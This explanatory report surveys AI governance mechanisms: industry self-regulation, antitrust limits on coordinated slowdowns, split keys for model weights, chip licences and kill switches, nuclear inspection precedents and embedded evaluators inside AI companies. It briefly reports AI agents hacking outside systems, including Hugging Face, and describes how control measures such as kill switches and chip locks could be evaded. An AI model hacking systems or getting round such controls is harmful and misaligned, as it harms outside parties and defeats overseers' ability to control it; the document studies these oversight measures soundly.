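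FINRA also depends on the industry's money, but brokers can't take their business elsewhere, as banks could when an agency was too strict. With the three independent reviewers from the earlier example, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.8% if all three must agree, but 49% if a company can keep trying until one approves.

On this point the White House commitment looks more like the rating agencies than like FINRA, because each company hires its own auditor. SAFA could help by certifying auditors, but a company could still pick the most lenient certified auditor. It would be safer for SAFA to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

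Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate three jobs. Organisations that take no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, which can handle classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

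This would stop a company from paying for the definition it has to meet. Finding enough neutral money is harder. Governments could supply it, but they also have interests in the technology, and a charity may not want to fund the work for decades. A compulsory levy on AI companies is a reasonable compromise if they have no say in how the body spends it. Nguyen and colleagues reject industry money for writing the standards, but FINRA's experience suggests that the power to withdraw the money or choose the examiner is a bigger problem than where the money comes from.

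### Secrets, allies and access

AI evaluators could find something more dangerous than the frauds FINRA's examiners look for, such as a way to break into a country's power grid. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want the public to see unclassified ratings, the developer to get confidential findings, and only people with security clearance to see the details of dangerous capabilities.

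Under such a system, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a procedure to follow when they found the cryptographic weaknesses. Banks would not necessarily have learned much more, since a public rating cannot reveal which algorithm to replace. But someone other than the companies and the White House could have checked whether the secrecy was justified. Nguyen and colleagues want to settle the rules before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

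They also expect allies to be reluctant to let an American body, funded by American companies, judge international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups and protect funding for work on privacy and similar issues. Altman's international forum is a more ambitious answer to the same problem. Allied seats would make a certificate more useful abroad, but more people would be able to leak the evaluators' findings.

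None of this helps if the evaluators can't access the models. Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it next time. Nguyen and colleagues propose contracts lasting several years that tie a company's funding to access, so that it couldn't quietly drop one and keep the other. The contracts would also cover models the company uses only internally. Access to those models seems more important than the 30-day review, because a model can do serious damage inside a company long before anyone schedules its release.

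It is also unclear what the evaluators should certify. Developers change their models after release, models become too capable for the benchmarks, and many test results lack a stated margin of error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model on a particular day. Hassabis's pre-release review would test a model at only one point, so it would need to be combined with something like this.

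But a process works only if managers follow it. On the day of the White House signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had a way to raise warnings might have passed the company. The auditor would also have to find out what happened to the warnings, which requires continuing access to staff and records.

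### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

A company can slow its AI development by itself, but an agreement between competitors to do so may break antitrust law. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to produce less. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised one another not to train larger models for six months, a customer could argue that they had agreed to restrict output.

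A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that slowed down together to escape a dangerous race would be making a similar claim.

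Shared testing standards are much less risky, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A company can still face antitrust liability if it uses them against rivals. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield a maker of steel electrical conduit from such liability after it had helped pack a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. If SAFA wrote standards that only its founders could meet, an open-source developer could cite that case.

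FINRA faces less antitrust risk because courts have held that antitrust law sometimes doesn't apply to conduct the SEC closely supervises. An AI body might get similar protection if Congress created it and a federal agency supervised it. By going ahead without government oversight, SAFA's founders are giving up their best legal argument for the coordinated slowdown Hassabis wanted.

The White House commitment may reduce the antitrust risk a little. Austin writes that the companies had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to working together on safety, and that federal approval for their regular meetings looks like "a soft antitrust waiver". But a president's approval doesn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing.

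It may not protect them from the president either. Weeks before the signing, Trump had warned that any AI company trying to slow down could face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, had also opened an investigation of the industry, which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced the morning after he attended the signing. Austin concludes that the administration can approve the coordination it likes and punish the rest. The investigation is weak evidence for this, since it concerns harm to consumers, but Trump's threat was explicit. A company that proposed a pause at one of the regular meetings would be taking a risk.

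### The public backstop

FINRA's members obey it partly because the SEC backs it. The closest equivalent to the SEC for AI is the federal testing centre, CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than 1% of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026.

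The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's safety reports were no longer public.

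The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

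Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that publishes nothing would be useful to the government but not to anyone trying to check on it. A standards body that relied on the centre's tests would have the same problem.

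Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force", which includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so he knows how a government supervises a self-regulatory organisation. But the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the September commitment.

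Congress could create a proper regulator. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes two proposals. Senator John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, a power SAFA lacks, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet department is in place. Neither proposal had become law by early December, and in September Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI.

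Britain's testing institute is better funded than the American centre, but British law has a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that Britain lacks, among other things, statutory powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous systems. More money alone would therefore not turn the American centre into an equivalent of the SEC.

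State law and private lawsuits fill part of the gap. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. SAFA's standards could help plaintiffs win such cases, because a court could compare what a company did with what its own industry considers safe. But they could also protect a careless company that had met a weak standard.

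### The case for self-regulation

The usual argument for letting the industry regulate itself is that it has the experts and the money, and can change a testing rule without waiting for Congress. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, adds that a federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, the president can dismiss the heads of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. That control would be a serious weakness if a president wanted to misuse AI.

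Gadinis also argues that companies already do much of what a regulator would ask of them. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, and in one it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and published a way it had found to bypass the model's safeguards. Gadinis thinks the industry still lacks a written standard and independent auditors to check that each company meets it.

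His model is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who gave up ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

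This is the most promising route for SAFA, since a government that can only veto appointments would find it hard to dictate a test result. But the accountants reformed because a public regulator had something they wanted. Auditing accounts has also needed more government involvement than writing standards. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then ended the American audit profession's self-regulation and created a new overseer under the SEC.

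Gadinis's political argument also weakens the case for the FINRA model. The SEC now answers to the White House like other agencies, so putting it in charge of an AI body would not shield that body from presidential influence. It would help to split the supervision, for example by having a federal agency approve SAFA's rules while states and allied governments share the veto over appointments.

SAFA's founders have little reason to accept such a veto unless others refuse to rely on their certificates without it. American regulators seem unlikely to do that soon, but foreign governments and large customers could. If the European Union, Britain and a few big banks rejected SAFA's certificates until it had an independent board, they would be doing roughly what the SEC did for accounting.

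## Splitting the keys to model weights and data centres

A company or government that has a model's weights and enough chips can ignore a standards body's refusal to certify the model or a treaty's ban on releasing it. Cryptography could make such decisions harder to ignore. The parties would encrypt the weights, which makes them useless without the key, and then divide the key so that nobody can use it until enough parties agree.

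### Dividing a key

Suppose eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses this puzzle to introduce a method that gives each person a single number. Under this threshold rule, written k-of-n, any k of the n people can recover the secret, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

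The simplest version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. To set up a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer chooses a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and gives each person the line's height at a different point.

Say the secret is 5. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap round after 10, as hours do on a clock. The dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 3, so the line is

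q(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11)

At x = 1 the height is 8. At x = 2 it is 11, which wraps round to 0, and at x = 3 it is 14, which wraps round to 3. The three shares are therefore 8, 0 and 3, and any two of them recover the secret:

| Shares combined | Slope of the line | Height at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which is 5 |
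| 8 and 3 | 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6, over two steps: 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

The person who holds only the 8 knows one point on the line. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if the secret were 7, the slope would be 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely. Without the wrapping, a share of 8 would reveal that the secret is at most 8, because the slope is a number from 0 to 10 and can't be negative.

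For a higher threshold, such as six of nine, the dealer uses a formula with terms up to x⁵, which takes six points to determine. A real key is a very large number, so the dealer also replaces 11 with a much larger prime. Each share is about as long as the secret, so it makes sense to split a short key instead of the weights themselves, which would require every party to store a file about as large as the model.

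Someone with too few shares cannot recover the key with any amount of computing power, because those shares don't contain the missing information. A mathematical discovery like those of December 2026 might break the encryption around the weights, but not the splitting of the key. The weak point is the dealer, who sees the whole key. To avoid trusting a person with it, the parties could have a sealed device generate the key and the shares in front of them all.

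### Six of nine founders

Forethought wants the nine founders of the joint AGI project to hold parts of the encrypted weights, to guard against an American takeover of the project. Decrypting the model would, "if technically feasible", require two thirds of the founders (six) to agree.

With a six-of-nine key, a thief would have to steal six shares, and the project could lose three without losing access to the model. The founders could also replace their shares regularly. Shamir points out that a dealer can draw a new curve through the same secret, after which old shares do not combine with new ones. If the shares were replaced every year, a spy who stole three one year and three the next could not reconstruct the key.

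But this key does not match the project's voting rules, which let the United States block any major decision. Each founder has an equal share of the key, so six allies could decrypt a model even if the United States had blocked its deployment.

The project could fix the mismatch by giving important members more shares, which is another of Shamir's ideas. If the United States held four shares, each of the eight allies held one and the threshold were nine of the twelve, the United States could decrypt the model with any five allies, but the allies could not decrypt it without the United States. The allies would be just as well protected against an American seizure, since the United States would still need five of them. However, if the United States lost its four shares, nobody could decrypt the model again.

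### Running and stopping

The founders' leaders would also have access to the kill switches in the project's data centres. The system is hard to seize if six founders must agree to run a model but any one can stop it. A president who wanted to use the model against the allies' wishes would need five of the eight to help decrypt it and all eight to leave it running.

This arrangement is also easy to obstruct, but needless stops would be much less likely if two or three leaders had to act together. In the table, each of the nine founders independently orders a needless stop in one review out of twenty, and each of the eight allies has a 50% chance of responding to an American seizure.

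| Founders needed to stop the system | Chance of a needless stop in one review | Chance that the allies stop a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 37% | 99.6% |
| Any two | 7% | 96% |
| Any three | 0.8% | 86% |

Requiring two founders looks like the best compromise. But the last column is probably too optimistic, because allies that rely on the United States for defence might all hold back for the same reason.

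Another weakness of a kill switch is that somebody has to use it and the signal has to arrive. A government that seized a data centre could block the signal by cutting the cable first. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes chips that work only while they have a recent licence and stop when it runs out, so cutting the cable would eventually shut them down. If each renewal needed approval from six of the nine founders, any four could stop the system by not approving the renewal.

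The system can also stop when nobody wants it to, for example because a network fails or an election delays a signature. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to deliver a new one by satellite or even by hand. Longer licences prevent more accidental shutdowns but give whoever seizes the data centre longer to use it. A week-long licence might be reasonable for a model that hospitals rely on, but a week is a very long time for a stolen model with superhuman hacking skills to keep running.

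### Chips that need several signatures

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares such licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that some existing chips could support the licences within a year through a change to their firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. Someone with physical access to a chip and expensive equipment might still bypass the restriction.

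The 2025 design tries to make this impractical by putting thousands of small "security blocks" in every chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner.
3. Whoever controls the licensing key signs that number, which turns it into a licence that works only once.
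4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

Here the parties would share the key that signs licences. *Resourced Authority*, a model of AI governance from August 2026, says that authority lies in this key and suggests that representatives could hold it jointly, with a minimum number needed to sign. They would sign one licence for each generation of a model, and the chips would enforce it without contacting them again. Nine governments could not approve every computation, so something like this is necessary. But representatives who sign once per generation would have little control in between, so they would want to keep the separate kill switches.

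A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British government research funder, and describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The design seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The second processor could enforce rules about what the chip computes as well as how much, and could erase its secrets if somebody opened the box. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEGs as "conceptual".

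By 2026 nobody had built the multi-party version. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms closest to shared control did badly:

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | Currently deployable | Does not reach privately owned data centres |
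| Off-switches inside chips | Requires research and development | Needs a new generation of chips |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires research; politically speculative | States will not want a foreign power to hold the switch |
| Several parties approve each training run | Speculative | No prototype |

Designers had not settled how to choose the signatories for the last of these, or what should happen if one did not answer. Having several countries share the power to disable chips might overcome the political objection in the third row, but Ansari found no detailed design for that either.

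Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. If AGI arrives as soon as Demis Hassabis expects, an AGI project would have to rely at first on firmware locks and security guards.

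*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption, not technical feasibility. That may be true of simple licences, which one regulator could issue, but not yet of multi-party approval, because there is no product to adopt.

The December discoveries add a further problem. Petrie's main design checks licences with a common signature algorithm and fixes the public key in the chip's circuits so that nobody can tamper with it. If the algorithm turned out to be weak, the owner could not repair the chip with a software update. It now looks essential to follow Petrie's recommendation and mix several kinds of block in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

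### The internet's root key

A shared key already protects part of the internet. When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures let it check that nobody has altered the answer. The chain of signatures ends at a single key, the root key signing key. An affiliate of ICANN keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

Seven "crypto officers" serve each site, 14 in all. They come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to *Trusted Community Representatives*, a list kept by IANA, the ICANN department responsible for central internet registries. Three of a site's seven officers must take part before a device will use the key. Officers may not be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Seven other people hold shares of a key that protects the backup, and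 any five can rebuild that key by secret sharing, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

The officers usually meet four times a year, each time to sign the keys that will protect the root for three months. They held the 62nd ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) has a recording of the live broadcast.

This has worked for 16 years, partly because the ceremonies take place well before anyone needs the signatures. In February 2020 a safe jammed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling it open. The Register (2020) reported that this was the first delay in ten years. Three officers could stay for the extra days, and one of them wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the schedule had enough slack to absorb long delays. Two months later the pandemic kept officers at home. Digital Watch's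 *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and staff stood in for them. That ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three.

The emergency rules are a less reassuring model for AI. The officers hold keys to deposit boxes inside the facility, not pieces of the root key. The boxes contain the cards that activate the device, and the published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. If too few officers are available and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells the operator to drill the boxes open and film the event.

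Whoever controls the building can therefore use the key without the officers. This arrangement is sensible for the internet, where the worst outcome is probably that nobody can sign, and filming makes misuse easy to detect. In an AGI project, however, the host government is the party the other founders most need to restrain. The other founders should keep their shares of the key in their own countries, and the project should have no emergency procedure that lets the host act without them.

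### Two keys for a missile

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles at bases in eastern England. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) made launching them "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Britain owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads.

The two air forces first considered storing all the warheads at one base, but getting the missiles ready would then have taken up to 57 hours. Instead they installed two keys, a British officer's to start the missile and an American officer's to arm the warhead. This allowed a launch in 15 minutes. It was a compromise, because keeping the warheads miles away would have made them harder to seize. An AGI project would face the same choice between storing the key shares abroad and keeping them next to the computers for speed.

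Members of Parliament doubted that Britain had an equal say. George Brown told the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, that Britain would have much less control over the missiles than over its own bombers (Hansard, 1958). Sandys replied that a launch would need a positive decision by both governments, but would not explain how they would reach one. In June 1958, the two governments agreed on a secret consultation procedure, which *A matter of joint decision* traces from declassified documents.

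Nobody ever had to launch a Thor missile under the dual-key system, but the Cuban Missile Crisis strained it. In October 1962, American strategic forces went on high alert several days before British bomber command raised its alert level, so the two people with keys to the same missile were at different states of readiness. The founders of an AGI project could easily disagree in the same way about whether an emergency had begun.

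Both governments could veto a launch, but the United States had more power over whether the arrangement continued. In May 1962 it told Britain that its support for Thor would end in 1964, and Britain decided to retire the missiles. An ally with a share of a model's key would have a similar problem if the model ran on American chips in American data centres.

### What a split key cannot protect

The Thor officers could keep control of a warhead for years by keeping their keys. But a computer has to decrypt model weights to use them, and anyone who copies them at that moment no longer needs anyone else's share of the key. Some chips reduce this risk by keeping data in a protected area that even the data centre's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Ansari reports that the version on Nvidia's H100 chip could not protect a job spread across many chips, which any frontier model needs, although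 Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older version.

The host state also controls the building. It can send in soldiers, disconnect the kill switches and give its engineers as long as they need with the chips. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to defeat a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a government with physical access as a harder case, which is the one that worries Forethought. If the allies shut down their own data centres after a seizure, the American government would still have the half of the project's compute on its territory and, if it had a copy of the weights, the whole model.

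Finally, nobody can divide what engineers know. The people who trained the model remember which methods worked, and a government that employed enough of them could train a replacement on the chips it had seized. Locking the chips is therefore more useful than encrypting the weights, because it would also stop the government from training a replacement. But the locks would have to resist those engineers, who might have help from a very capable AI.

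Breaking thousands of locks or training a new model would still take time, and a government could hardly do either by accident. A split key could give the other founders weeks or months of warning. The value of that warning depends on whether they can tell what the chips are doing and on what they can threaten in return.

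## Inspection and penalties

Governments faced both problems in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs but other countries were likely to build them. The State Department asked a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, how countries could control atomic energy together. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their answer, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which was also named after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

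### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The advisers decided that inspecting national plants would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

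International ownership would make a breach easy to recognise. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, a national plant breaks the rules whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so if a government seized the ones on its territory, the other countries would be alarmed and would still have plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate at the United Nations, presented a revised version in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

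The Americans feared that a ban without inspection would bind them but not the Soviet Union, a closed country with a huge army in Europe. A penalty that the offender could veto would deter nobody. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs. Soviet officials suspected that inspectors would also spy. American allies had a majority at the UN, so without the veto they would have decided whom to punish.

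The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would first ban and destroy all atomic bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

Acheson had opposed the clause on the veto. He thought that only war could stop a great power from building bombs, and that other countries could go to war whatever the voting rule was. In his view, Baruch had offended the Soviet Union for a power that added little against it. The veto matters much more when the offender is a small country with a powerful ally.

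### Inspection without ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but leaves ownership to countries. It mostly measures nuclear material. Countries declare how much uranium and plutonium they have, and inspectors check these declarations using records, seals, cameras and dust samples. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

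A country breaks its agreement if it hides material or refuses access. The agency's 35-member board can find a breach, and no country has a veto. The board can cut off technical help, but it has to turn to the Security Council for anything harsher.

North Korea tested every step of this process. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste stores that it had not declared. On 9 February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against.

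The referral came seven weeks after the demand, but the case then stalled. In May the Security Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and China still abstained. China opposed sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. The United States considered bombing the nuclear site but in 1994 negotiated a freeze in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

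That deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The board referred the country to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the first referral.

The inspectors and the board both did their jobs. China's veto was part of the problem, but a vote without vetoes would not have removed the risk of a war in Korea.

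After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing regular inspections. The inspectors had been able to see little outside the sites Iraq declared. Many countries have since agreed to give the agency wider access. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres.

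### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for halting work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

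The main measure would be training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum.

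Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore escape monitoring but would be nearly useless for a banned training run.

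A hundred hidden clusters could finish the banned run in about two weeks if they worked together without losing speed. This would be illegal, because the treaty would count them as one large cluster, but inspectors would still have to find 1,600 chips spread across a hundred buildings. Scher and colleagues would search for them using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site that its owner has not declared.

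If the council had to approve each challenge inspection, the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may hesitate to accuse each other even when inspections are hard to block.

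Counting chips would also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today. The treaty would therefore also ban research towards superintelligence, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. This is the weakest part of the design, because inspectors can't detect ideas through physical measurements such as weight or power consumption, and they would need to understand the banned research themselves.

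The treaty defines a breach using an idea from the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the company intended. Similarly, under the 1946 proposals, the owner of an illegal enrichment plant could not have defended it as a power project.

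Penalties would start with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could end with action to disrupt the project. The draft also has a dispute procedure, meant to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions". If the council decides by consensus, it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent. Each would rely on its own intelligence and threats, as Acheson expected great powers to do. China or the United States could also protect an ally, which would recreate the problem of North Korea.

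Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, could leak secrets through inspections and might help authoritarian governments watch researchers. They also worry about how quickly a country could break out of the treaty. The chips would still exist, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but the world would lose the useful AI that runs on those chips.

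### Chips as a reward

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes allowing frontier training under supervision. The plan combines national regulators, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and the allied AI project discussed earlier. Only companies and countries that follow the rules would get advanced chips.

National regulators would do most of the inspecting. A company would have to tell its government before starting a frontier training run. The paper, dated September 2024, sets the threshold for such runs at 10^26 FLOP, rising over time. Later, the company might need approval based on a risk assessment. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and could visit to check for tampering. The international agency would check that each country's rules and inspections met a common standard.

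One proposed check is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. If a fraction f of the chips is secretly in use and the auditor tests s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the chips in a data centre are in secret use, testing 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, even if the data centre has 100,000 chips. This assumes the test detects every chip in secret use. Auditors can also test only the chips they know about, so the chips agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity and tracks its owners.

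A company that trained a frontier model without giving notice would have its run halted, could face sanctions and might lose the right to collect large numbers of chips. A country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The threat to withhold chips is plausible because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for the nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

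Cutting off a country's chip imports mostly delays it from building a dangerous model. If better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to a third each year, a country that has only a ninth of what it needs today will have enough in two years without importing anything. China also makes its own chips, and the United States could hardly be denied chips that American companies design.

| | IAEA | Draft superintelligence treaty | Belfield's institutions |
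|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Uranium and plutonium | Training compute, location and use of chips, research | Training compute, use of chips, quality of national regulation |
| Who inspects | The agency's staff | Inspectors under a technical body, plus national intelligence agencies | National regulators and auditors, checked by an international agency |
| What counts as a breach | Hidden material or refused access | Training above the limits, unmonitored clusters, banned research | Unreported or unsafe training; a country without certified regulation |
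| What follows | Report to the Security Council | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Training halted; no more advanced chips |

### Letting evaluators into the companies

Neither AI design exists, but outside inspectors have started work inside two companies, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised them employee-like access on 12 September 2026. Under Amodei's plan, the inspectors would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

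Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published the minimum conditions under which such evaluations would be credible:

1. Evaluators are independent, control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after redactions that are limited in time and purpose.
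4. Companies cannot retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators see what senior employees doing the same work would see, and can talk to staff alone.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's seven principles included time to fix problems before publication. This is normal in computer security, but it needs a deadline, or a company could delay a report by fixing problems slowly.

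Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. METR staff had been working at the company since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week stay by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

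OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

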